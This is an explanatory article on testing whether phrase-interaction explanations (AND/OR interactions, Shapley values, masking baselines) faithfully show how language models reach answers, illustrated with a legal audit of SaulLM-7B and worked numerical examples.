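# Do phrase-interaction explanations show how a language model reasons? How to test them

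## What an interaction explanation claims, and two ways it can mislead

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). To explain one of its answers, an analyst usually asks which parts of the input made that answer more or less likely. An interaction explanation does this by splitting the output score, a single number for the strength of the answer, into effects of single phrases and effects of combinations of phrases. A phrase here is one or more words that the analyst shows to the model or hides from it as a unit. Auditors in law or medicine have a practical interest in such explanations because a correct answer can rest on the wrong part of the text, and a test that only counts correct answers will miss this.

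### From single phrases to combinations

Attribution is the older and simpler approach. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a neutral baseline input. For a text, this means one number per word or phrase, which a coloured heat map can show at a glance.

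Scoring each word separately can mislead when words change each other's meaning. Suppose a model reads the two-word review "not bad", and its score for "positive review" is 0 when it sees neither word, −1 when it sees only "not", −3 when it sees only "bad" and +2 when it sees both (the numbers are invented). The separate effects add up to −4, so the interaction between the words must add 6 to bring the total to +2. An attribution method that scores only single words has to divide that +6 between them. Shapley values, a popular attribution method from game theory, average what each word adds over the two possible orders of adding the words. "Not" adds −1 if it comes first and +5 if it comes second, an average of +2. "Bad" adds −3 if it comes first and +3 if it comes second, an average of 0. These averages make "not" look positive and "bad" look irrelevant, even though each word alone lowers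 the score.

Real models show the same pattern. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. Most single words in a review pushed the model towards a negative prediction, but "not" and "bad" together had a strong positive effect that led to the positive prediction. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues give the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where attribution methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment and miss the double negative. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) had already stated the general expectation that negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies.

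Interactions come in two kinds. An AND interaction counts only when every phrase in its set is visible. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example of "raining cats and dogs", where hiding any one of the four words removes the effect of "heavy rain". An OR interaction counts when at least one phrase in its set is visible. If a review calls a film boring and disappointing, either word is enough to trigger the negative effect, and adding the other does not trigger it again. A set may also contain just one phrase, so an interaction explanation can also include the effects of individual phrases, which attribution methods are designed to measure.

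*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which supplies the running case below, draws a strong claim about the model from such a list of effects. It calls the interactions "inference patterns" because, added up, they reproduce the model's score however the analyst masks the text. Masking means hiding phrases, for example by replacing their internal vectors with neutral ones. The paper says this match only "partially guarantees" that reading. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, from the same research group in Shanghai, is more cautious still and denies that the match is the ultimate guarantee of a faithful explanation.

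### An axe, a shovel and one correct answer

The case comes from a collection of Chinese criminal cases, with the names changed. On the morning of 22 December 2013, Andy and Bob deceived Charlie, and the three argued. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, leaving him slightly injured. Bob hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. In their 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues gave an English translation of the case to SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a model trained on English legal texts, and asked for the judgment on Andy. The model correctly answered "Assault".

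An ordinary accuracy test would check only the answer, but the auditor also wants to know what in the text produced it. "Chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" describe what Andy did and its results, so lawyers would expect them to affect the judgment. "With a shovel" and "death" belong to Bob's part of the story, and the legal experts who labelled the phrases for the audit marked them as forbidden, meaning that they must not affect the judgment on Andy. Yet the extracted interactions gave both phrases large effects, with "with a shovel" pushing the score towards "Assault" and "death" pushing it away. This raises the question of whether the model really used details about Bob to judge Andy.

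### Artefact or spurious pattern

The effect may be an artefact, produced by the explanation method and not by the model's ordinary use of the text. For example, the analyst computes interactions from the model's scores on many partly hidden versions of the case, and a case description with half its phrases missing may resemble nothing in the model's training. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that methods which score such mixtures of real and baseline input could generate artefacts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to choices that a study leaves unstated, including the choice of baseline.

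Interaction methods also require choosing how much of the score to explain by AND interactions and how much by OR interactions. In their 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues ran the same extraction twice on the same BERT model and input, changing only the starting values of the search for that division. The 100 strongest interactions of each kind from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. The model was the same in both runs, so the difference came entirely from the method.

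The other possibility is a spurious pattern, where the model depends on something that should not affect the answer. For example, its score for "Assault" might rise whenever a weapon appears in the text, regardless of who is holding it. The explanation would then be accurately describing a flaw in the model.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the model was faulty and one explanation of its failures was misleading. The researchers rewrote the trolley problem, a dilemma about pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, to remove the moral ambiguity and make "True" clearly the right answer. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly 8% of the time. SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, attributed the failures to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing "trolley" with "tram"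 or "streetcar" made little difference. An interaction method found a joint effect of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate fell almost to zero. The model had a real fault, apparently a response to the familiar wording of the dilemma, but the word-by-word explanation pointed to the wrong repair. The researchers had to edit the text to discover this, because studying the heat map more closely would not have revealed it.

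An auditor who finds an artefact needs a better explanation, but the artefact is not evidence against the model. A spurious pattern is a reason to retrain the model or avoid using it on such cases.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produces its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took these terms from earlier authors, found that many papers blurred the distinction, and argued for testing faithfulness separately from plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests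 of faithfulness must not involve human judgment, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Current usage follows them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses agreement with passages people highlighted as a proxy for plausibility. Sun also compared three types of explanation, and the type based on interactions between spans of text did best on most measures. However, it showed a trade-off between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with people. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, and that a convincing explanation can leave out what influenced the model.

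The expert labels in the legal audit measure agreement with experts, which is a matter of plausibility, so they cannot help to show that the interactions are faithful. In the audit, faithfulness is taken as settled on other grounds, and disagreement with the experts is then treated as a defect in the model. This reasoning is sound if those grounds hold.

Crossing the two questions gives four situations.

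| | The explanation agrees with the experts | The explanation disagrees with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model relies on phrases that justify the answer. This counts in the model's favour, for this input. | The model has a spurious pattern, unless the experts mislabelled a phrase. Correct the model or restrict its use. |
| **Unfaithful** | False reassurance. Conclude nothing about the model, which may still have a spurious pattern. | False alarm from an artefact. Conclude nothing about the model, and repair the explanation. |

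The auditor can see which column a case falls in, but not which row. If the interactions for Andy's case had put all their weight on "bit" and "slightly injured", the experts would not have objected, but the explanation could still have been wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it.

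In the right-hand column, the experts raise the same-sounding objection in both rows. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, called it impossible to tell whether a heat map that looks wrong to an expert is an artefact of the method or reflects something the network learned badly. Sundararajan and colleagues had already reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish among faults in the model, faults in the method and side effects of altering the input. "Impossible" is too strong in general, since swapping four words did expose the model's fault in the trolley case, but it is right when disagreement with experts is the only evidence.

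The line between the rows is not sharp, either. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation and propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. A list of interactions can also be faithful in parts, right about "bit" and wrong about "death". And because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, with tests that do not always agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine three accepted tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The first compares the score changes that an explanation predicts with the changes that occur when the input varies. The second keeps only the words the explanation selects and checks whether the score holds up. The third deletes those words and measures how far the score falls. They show that any two of these tests can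 rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. An auditor who reports that an explanation "passed a faithfulness test" therefore has to name the test and say why it suits the question.

### Two meanings of "the model's reasoning"

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should be faithful to. Shanklin and colleagues say it is the model's behaviour for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg say it is the model's reasoning process, and they ask what that process is without settling the question. "Reasoning process" can mean how the output depends on the input, that is, which changes to the text would change the score and by how much. It can also mean the computation inside the model that turns the input into the output.

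Interactions are computed entirely from output scores, so they describe how the output depends on the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this desirable for attribution. They require that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions, however differently they are built, and call this implementation invariance. Two such networks also have identical interactions if the analyst hides text in the same way for both. Many tests of faithfulness rely on the further assumption that models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way, in which case the two meanings would coincide. Jacovi and Goldberg identified that assumption in the literature but left debate over its merits to others. Herrewijnen and colleagues think it is a poor fit for today's language models, which can give different outputs for the same input across runs.

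With negation, the same interaction can mean very different things. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could construct an internal representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and other alternatives. Either method could produce the same interaction between "not" and "amphibian". The researchers intervened on the internal components of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found both methods in use, with construction the more prominent.

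They also found a shortcut that works against both. Some attention modules (the components that move information between positions in the text) in the later layers promote the answer that would be right without the "not". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer on 50.5% of the negated prompts, and on 67.8% after the researchers disabled late attention modules. An interaction computed from the output score would combine the negation mechanism and the shortcut into one net figure. A figure near zero could mean that the model ignored "not", or that two strong mechanisms almost cancelled out.

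Faithful interactions can show whether the mention of Bob's shovel raised the score for "Assault", because they measure how the output depends on the input. From this case, Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model tends to memorise sensitive words such as weapons together with verdicts and does not work out who did what. That conclusion is about what happens inside the model, and output scores for a single case cannot establish it.

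## Choosing the phrases, the score and the way of hiding text

Before computing interactions, an auditor has to decide which pieces of the text count as phrases, which score to explain, and what to replace a hidden phrase with. Each decision can change the interactions even though the model stays the same.

### Ten phrases and a visible background

Testing every combination of n phrases requires running the model on 2^n versions of the text, one for each choice of which phrases to hide. Ten phrases give 1,024 versions, and twenty give over a million. Studies therefore use about ten phrases, unless they estimate the interactions in longer inputs from a sample of versions. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, chose ten words or phrases from each prompt, and Chen and colleagues chose ten from each legal case.

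All the other words stay visible. With the ten phrases hidden, the violent part of Andy's case still reads: "Andy ___ Charlie ___ and ___ Charlie, causing Charlie to be ___. Bob ___ Charlie ___, ___ Charlie and causing Charlie's ___." A reader can still tell who was involved, and the question at the end of the prompt asks what crime Andy committed. These words may also push the score towards "Assault", but the explanation has no entry for them. The starting score, which is the score with all ten phrases hidden, includes part of their influence, and the effects of the ten phrases include the rest.

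For example, suppose "with a shovel" raises the score by 0.8, while "Bob" and "with a shovel" together lower it by 0.7, because the model connects the shovel with Bob. An auditor who can hide both phrases will find both effects. If "Bob" is always visible, the auditor finds only their sum, an effect of +0.1 for "with a shovel". In general, the measured effect of a set of phrases is its own effect plus all its joint effects with the background text that stays visible. The list for Andy's case therefore cannot show directly whether the model linked the shovel to Bob. There is still a good reason to leave the names visible, because without them nobody could tell from the text who held the shovel, and counting it against Andy would not be a clear mistake.

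The results also depend on the size of the phrases. The interaction of +6 between "not" and "bad" in the earlier example disappears if "not bad" counts as one phrase, which then has a single effect of +2. Chen and colleagues use short phrases such as "hit" in Andy's case, but some examples in their labelling guide are whole clauses, such as "Charlie stabbed Bob with a knife", so hiding the phrase hides the name along with the act. Counts of simple and complex interactions mean little unless the phrases are of similar size.

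In the audit, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases, and the researchers made sure that removing all ten would substantially change the judgment. This guards against the remaining text revealing the judgment by itself. But when a case has two attackers, informative phrases can also describe the second one. In Andy's case, four of the ten describe what Bob did and four describe Andy's own offence. The same model could get a better result with six phrases about Andy and two about Bob. The researchers also shortened the case descriptions, kept only cases that the model judged correctly, and added emotional words or occupations to some cases to test their influence. These choices suit a search for faults, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common the faults are in ordinary case files.

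The set is probably badly chosen if hiding all the phrases hardly changes the score, since the background is then enough to produce the answer. Another sign is that the effects change a lot when the auditor swaps one phrase for another from the background. If a case depends on who did what, adding "Andy" and "Bob" to the set for one run is worthwhile, though that run needs 4,096 versions.

### One number for the answer

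The audit explains the summed log-odds of the answer's tokens:

v(x) = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + … + log(pₘ / (1 − pₘ))

Here x is the prompt, with or without hidden phrases, and m is the number of tokens in the answer. Each p is the probability the model gives to an answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the score is about 2.2 + 1.4 = 3.6. If hiding a phrase lowers the first probability to 0.5 and doesn't change the second, the score falls to 0 + 1.4 = 1.4, and the deletion effect is −2.2.

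Log-odds can still show changes when a probability is close to 1 and has little room to rise. The choice of scale also affects what counts as an interaction. Suppose a one-token answer has a starting probability of 0.5 and two phrases each multiply its odds by nine. Either phrase alone raises the probability to 0.9, and both together raise it to 0.988. On the log-odds scale, each phrase adds 2.2 and both add 4.4, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, the same outputs give an interaction of about −0.31, because each phrase adds 0.4 but both add only 0.488. Zhang and colleagues allow either log-odds or the model's raw output value for the answer (the logit), so a report has to state its scale before readers can compare its interactions with another study's.

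Adding up token scores can also mislead. In the answer "Intentional Injury", the second word is easy to predict from the first. If hiding a phrase lowers the second word's probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the score drops by 2.3, slightly more than when the first word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5. An effect that looks like doubt about the charge may therefore come from a tiny change in how predictably the model completes a set expression. Listing each token's contribution separately shows when this happens.

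The score also tracks only one answer. When it falls, the model's top answer may now be another charge or just a synonym for the same one, so the auditor has to check the leading alternatives. Keeping the scored answer fixed does help comparisons. When Chen and colleagues changed a robbery victim's occupation from judge to volunteer, SaulLM's answer changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned", but they kept scoring "Robbery" so that both sets of interactions explained the same quantity.

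### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the audit does not cover this. Chen and colleagues do not mention written reasoning when they describe their masking. They ask for the charge in one word and end the prompt with "Answer: The specific charge is", so the next token is already part of the answer. One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, comes from a family trained to reason in writing, but here it had to answer at once.

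The interactions therefore describe snap judgments. Chen and colleagues found that interactions among few phrases dominated, and took this as a challenge to the assumption that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. Their measurement cannot support that conclusion, because the models had no chance to write such a chain. With reasoning switched on, a model might separate Andy's acts from Bob's before naming a charge, or it might still make the same mistake.

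An auditor could include the model's reasoning in two ways, but both have problems. The first is to keep the reasoning that the model wrote for the complete case and hide phrases only in the case description. But that reasoning will probably mention the axe, so hiding "with an axe" in the description would seem to matter little. The second is to have the model reason afresh for every version. The score then varies by chance from run to run, and averaging over 20 runs takes 20,480 reasoned answers for a single case. An auditor who does neither should state that the results apply only to direct answers.

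### What to put in place of a hidden phrase

Deletion is the simplest way to hide a phrase, but it shortens the text and puts words next to each other that do not belong together. Without "chased", the case reads "Andy Charlie with an axe". *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of language models that classify personality from text, avoids this problem by replacing hidden words with an underscore. It does not replace them with unrelated words, because those can bring in their own associations.

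Replacing a word with a padding or mask token keeps the text at its original length. Two recent interaction studies, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), use a mask token and justify it in identical words, as a way to remove a word's meaning without creating unnatural input. That is plausible for BERT, which was trained to fill in mask tokens. Most models that generate text were not trained that way, so for them a mask token may be as unnatural an input as any other filler. Some fillers are also worse than others. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a study of attribution methods, avoids the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because a model can attend heavily to them whatever the content.

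The auditor can also hide text by replacing its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. The model may respond to an all-zero vector or the mean of many embeddings as if it meant something, even though these replacements look neutral. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows this problem in images, where mean values appear as grey patches whose edges the model can mistake for shapes.

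Ren and colleagues propose training the baseline instead, and the legal audit follows them. They reason that hiding an input should remove every AND interaction that contains it and create no new ones. They illustrate this with the function f = w(p − 2)(q − 3), for an input where p = 3 and q = 4, so that f = w. The right baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, because either one makes the product zero. The explanation is then a single AND interaction between p and q with effect w. If the analyst uses 1 as the baseline for both, the function gives 2w with both inputs hidden, −2w with only p visible and −w with only q visible. The explanation now has a starting value of 2w, separate effects of −4w for p and −3w for q, and an interaction of 6w. These still add up to w, so checking the sum would not reveal that three of the four entries are artefacts.

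A wrong baseline tends to break one large interaction into many smaller ones. With ten wrong baselines, one ten-way interaction can turn into as many as 1,024. Ren and colleagues therefore search for the baseline values that make the effects of small sets as weak as possible. On 100 synthetic functions with known baselines, the search found the right value for at least 98% of the inputs. They also compared baselines on 20 small colour photographs, using a ratio that measures how much interaction strength remains or newly appears after masking. The ratio was 0.12 for the baseline found by the search, 0.66 for zero and 0.80 for the mean.

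The photograph result is less impressive than it looks, because the training and the test reward nearly the same thing. The method also assumes that the simplest explanation is the true one. If a model responds to many phrases separately, a baseline chosen to weaken such effects could hide some of them. The tests used formulas, tables and images, so they don't show how well a trained vector represents a missing phrase in a legal text.

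### Texts unlike anything in training

Whatever fills the gaps, a masked text may still be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training. The gaps are also large, since only 56 of the 1,024 versions of Andy's case hide two phrases or fewer. The AND effect of a single phrase compares the score when only that phrase is visible with the score when all ten are hidden (strictly, it compares the part of each score that the method assigns to AND interactions). The large effects of "with a shovel" and "death" are both single-phrase effects. When only "with a shovel" is visible, the shovel is the only sign of violence in the text, so a model that reads the full case well might still use it to guess.

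In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture of a large image collection with a constant value. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still held most of the information, and the first classifier failed mainly because such pictures were unfamiliar to it. To avoid this problem, their test for attribution methods, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered pictures and measures the fall in accuracy. The drawback for an auditor is that the retrained model is not the one under audit. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR is biased towards blurry attributions.

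If an auditor hides part of a finished model's input and the score changes, that change is a fact about the model, even if the altered input has gaps. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but they object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. If the filler that replaces the hidden text never occurred in that data, the model's response to it depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers with which training began, and these accidents influence every effect the auditor measures.

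Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of hiding words in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measuring how much accuracy fell. Mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the hidden words worked best. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another model and averaging the results was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. Training on partly hidden texts raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly removed the differences between the methods. It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points, and it is only an option for someone who can retrain the model before using it.

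The problem persists in larger models. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain answers when parts of the input are missing. They measure how far the frequencies of a model's answers on masked inputs are from those on complete inputs, with zero meaning no difference. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing words with a meaningless filler. Even after retraining on masked questions, the bias was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other, while retrained image models stayed below 0.03. The bias also depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden, which is a problem for a method that compares nearly empty texts with nearly complete ones.

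Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a linear adjustment of the model's outputs, fitted so that its answers on masked inputs match its answers on complete ones. This is a questionable target for an interaction audit, since the experts chose the ten phrases because the judgment should change without them. The adjustment also suits a short list of possible answers better than free text, where it may overfit.

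*LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model write fluent replacements for the hidden words, and reports more stable explanations than random masking gives. But each replacement adds its own meaning. If "in the street" replaces "with an axe", the measured effect depends on both phrases, not just on the removal of "with an axe".

### Repeating the analysis under several baselines

No way of hiding text is certain to be neutral, so it helps to use several and see which effects depend on the choice. *Jacobian Scopes* compares attribution methods first with zero vectors and then with padding tokens, and the ranking against rival methods held for both LLaMA and Qwen models. Chen and colleagues used one kind of baseline, the trained vector. An auditor could repeat their analysis as follows.

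1. Fix the phrases, the scored answer and the threshold for a salient interaction before looking at any results.
2. Choose at least three ways of hiding text that are likely to fail differently, for example a trained vector, a padding token and deletion.
3. For each, read the model's answers on the emptiest versions of many cases. If "theft" is the answer to a fifth of the complete cases and to most of the empty ones, hiding text itself pushes the model towards theft.
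4. Average the score over all versions with no phrase visible, with one visible, and so on up to ten. Zhang and colleagues found that this average usually rises smoothly for the answer under study. A sudden jump or a long fall is a reason to distrust the baseline, although phrases that truly count against the answer can also pull the average down.
5. Compute the interactions separately under each baseline. Keep those that are salient and have the same sign every time, and report the others as unresolved.

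This rule works well on the function of Ren and colleagues when w is positive. It removes the separate effects of p and q, which appear only under the wrong baselines, and keeps the interaction between p and q, which is positive in both analyses. But the size of the interaction is w in one analysis and 6w in the other, so an effect's survival is much better evidence of its sign than of its size. The rule can also discard a real effect because one of the baselines was poor. An effect that survives may still be an artefact of the gaps that all the baselines share, and only a test on complete, natural text can rule this out.

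## Computing the interactions

After choosing the phrases, the score and the way of hiding text, the auditor runs the model on every masked version and records the scores in a table. The auditor then uses arithmetic to calculate the interactions from these scores.

### AND interactions

Let v(T) be the output score when the model sees only the phrases in the set T, along with the background text. The AND interaction of a set S is

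I(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of phrases in S. The formula takes the score with all of S visible, subtracts the scores with one phrase missing, adds back those with two missing, and so on. The result is the part of the score for S that no smaller set of phrases explains.

Take the review "not bad" again, with a new set of invented scores for positive sentiment: v(none) = 0, v(not) = −0.2, v(bad) = −2.0 and v(both) = 1.0. The three effects are:

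- I(not) = v(not) − v(none) = −0.2
- I(bad) = v(bad) − v(none) = −2.0
- I(not, bad) = v(both) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(none) = 1.0 + 0.2 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.2

They add up to 1.0, the score for the full review. Hiding "not" removes two of them, and the remaining −2.0 is the score for "bad" alone. For any number of phrases, the score of a masked version equals the starting score plus the effects of all sets of phrases that are fully visible.

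*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) shows this for a BERT model and the earlier example "Her acting never fails to impress". The effects add up to +0.98, a positive review. Removing "never" removes every interaction that contains it, and the total falls to −0.96.

Shapley values can be computed from the same list, because each phrase's value is its own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it belongs to. "Not" gets −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4, and "bad" gets −2.0 + 1.6 = −0.4. A model that treated the two words separately, adding 1.4 for "not" and subtracting 0.4 for "bad", would have the same Shapley values. A reader who assumed the model worked this way would expect "bad" alone to score −0.4, but it scores −2.0.

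### OR interactions

The OR interaction of a set S is

I_OR(S) = minus the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(all phrases except T)

The OR formula works like the AND formula, except that it removes phrases from the complete text instead of adding them to the empty text. The OR effect of a single phrase is therefore how much the score drops when only that phrase is removed from the complete text.

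Suppose the "boring and disappointing" review scores −2 when either word or both are visible, and 0 otherwise. Removing one word from the full review doesn't change the score, so each word has an OR effect of 0, and the pair has an OR effect of −2. That one nonzero OR effect describes the whole pattern. Describing it with AND effects takes three, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, which cancels the second −2 when both words are visible. An OR pattern among ten phrases would take 1,023 AND effects.

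Using the wrong kind of interaction can also lead to odd interpretations. For "not bad", the OR formula gives +3.0 for "not", +1.2 for "bad" and −3.2 for the pair. These numbers reproduce all four scores exactly, but "bad" appears to make the review more positive.

### Splitting the score and dropping small effects

A real text is likely to contain both patterns, so Chen and colleagues split the score of every masked version into an AND part and an OR part:

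v_AND(T) = ½ v(T) + γ(T)

v_OR(T) = ½ v(T) − γ(T)

Here γ(T) is a number that can be adjusted separately for each version. The two parts add up to v(T) for any γ(T), so the explanation matches the model's scores under every split. The method chooses a split by searching for the γ values that minimize the total absolute size of all AND and OR effects, which tends to produce a few large effects and many close to zero.

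For "not bad", the sizes of the effects add up to 0.2 + 2.0 + 3.2 = 5.4 with only AND effects and 7.4 with only OR effects. A mixture can reduce the total to 5.0, the lowest possible, with an effect of −0.2 if at least one word is visible, another −1.8 if "bad" is visible, and +3.0 if both are visible. Other mixtures also total 5.0.

The auditor then keeps only the salient interactions, which in the audit are those with an absolute effect above 5% of the largest. The largest effect in Andy's case is −1.04, for "death", so the threshold would be about 0.05. Chen and colleagues report that only about 0.5% of interactions pass, or roughly ten of the 2,048 AND and OR effects that ten phrases produce.

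Each effect below the threshold is tiny, but together they can have a larger total size than the strong ones. In another case from the audit, about a punch that left a man in a coma, the 50 strongest effects in SaulLM had an average size of 0.078, and the other 1,998 averaged 0.005. The total is 50 × 0.078 = 3.9 for the strongest 50 and 1,998 × 0.005 ≈ 10 for the rest. Positive and negative effects can cancel when they are added, so a short list may still come close to the model's scores. But the match is only approximate once the auditor drops the small effects, so the auditor should report the size of the error.

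### The procedure and its cost

The full calculation runs as follows.

1. Get the model's answer to the complete text, and score that same answer throughout.
2. Run the model on all 2^n masked versions and record the scores.
3. Choose starting values for γ and split each score into its AND and OR parts.
4. Compute all the AND effects from the AND parts and all the OR effects from the OR parts.
5. Adjust γ to reduce the total absolute effect, and repeat step 4 until the total stops falling.
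6. Drop the effects below the threshold.
7. Use the remaining effects to predict the score of every masked version, and report the error.

Different starting values for γ can lead to different interactions, so steps 3 to 6 are worth repeating with several starting values. This needs no further runs of the model.

Step 2 takes the most computation, since every extra phrase doubles the number of runs. Step 4 takes little because a shortcut handles one phrase at a time. For each entry with the phrase visible, it subtracts the entry for the same version with the phrase hidden. In the "not bad" table, the pass for "not" changes the last entry from 1.0 to 3.0, and the pass for "bad" changes it to 3.2, which is the AND effect found above. Kang and colleagues note in *Learning to Understand* that the shortcut takes about n × 2^n operations for n phrases, or roughly 10,000 for ten.

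Zhang and colleagues use a newer version without γ. It searches for the AND and OR effects directly, again keeping their total size small, and allows a small error in matching each score. They set this tolerance at 2% of the average difference between the scores of the complete and the fully masked text. The models they tested averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input.

They also used R² to check how well the 100 strongest effects reproduce the scores. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. The result was 0.997. However, they fitted the effects to the same masked versions they used for the check, so the result shows how well 100 numbers can summarise a table of about a thousand. It does not show that the effects can predict a score the method has not seen. That hardly matters with ten phrases, because the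 table already contains every masked version, but it matters a great deal when the text is too long to try every version.

### Other ways to define an interaction

Other methods limit the order of the interactions, for example to single phrases and pairs. They then need a rule for handling effects that involve more phrases than the limit allows.

The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the AND effects of sets below the size limit unchanged. It divides the effect of each set above the limit equally among that set's subsets at the limit. Faith-Shap instead fits effects within the limit to reproduce the masked scores as closely as possible, giving some masked versions more weight than others. With both methods, the values add up to the difference in score between the complete and the fully masked text, but they need not match the scores of the partly masked versions.

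A simple case shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the score is 6 when three phrases are all visible and 0 when any of them is hidden.

| Method | What it reports | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| AND interactions | 6 for the set of three | Matches every masked version |
| OR interactions | +6 for each phrase, −6 for each pair, +6 for the set of three | Matches every masked version |
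| Shapley values | 2 for each phrase | Correct total for the complete text |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 for each phrase, 2 for each pair | Correct total, and exact AND effects below the limit |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1 for each phrase, 3 for each pair | Correct total, and the best weighted fit within the limit |
| Fourier coefficients | Eight values, each +0.75 or −0.75 | Matches every masked version if none is dropped |

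With two phrases visible, the true score is 0. The Shapley-Taylor values predict 2 and the Faith-Shap values predict 1. Faith-Shap gets closer only by giving each phrase a negative effect, although no phrase has any effect by itself. An auditor who saw −1 next to "with an axe" might conclude that the axe counted against "Assault".

AND effects suit an audit like Andy's because he can use each one to answer a concrete question about a particular set of phrases. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap values depend on the chosen limit, so researchers who use them have to state it. Even with a limit, listing every set soon becomes impractical for long texts, since 100 phrases form about 75 million sets of five.

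### Texts with hundreds of phrases

Ten phrases are enough for a shortened case description, but not for a contract or a medical record. Chen and colleagues suggest using an attribution method to find the important words first, then computing interactions only among those. This risks discarding words that matter mainly in combination. With the first set of invented scores for "not bad", the Shapley value of "bad" was 0, so a filter based on Shapley values would have removed "bad", one of the two words in the strongest interaction.

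The alternative is to run the model on a sample of masked versions and estimate the strong interactions from those. *Learning to Understand* draws on group testing, which was first used to reduce the number of blood tests. A laboratory mixes samples from many people and tests the mixtures, and when few people are ill, a modest number of tests is enough to find them. Similarly, a modest number of masked versions can reveal the interactions if only a few are nonzero. With K nonzero interactions among n phrases, the number of model runs grows in proportion to K × n, or more slowly if each interaction involves only a few phrases.

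The proof assumes that the interactions are scattered at random among all possible sets, which is unlikely for phrases in a sentence. In tests on models with about 20 inputs, a near-perfect match required a few thousand of the roughly one million possible AND effects, which is still far too many for a person to read.

The method is also sensitive to noise. Kang and colleagues report in *SPEX* that it fails in practice because AND effects magnify small irregularities in the scores. Computing the effect of a ten-phrase set requires adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If each score has an independent error of about 0.01, the effect is typically off by about 0.32.

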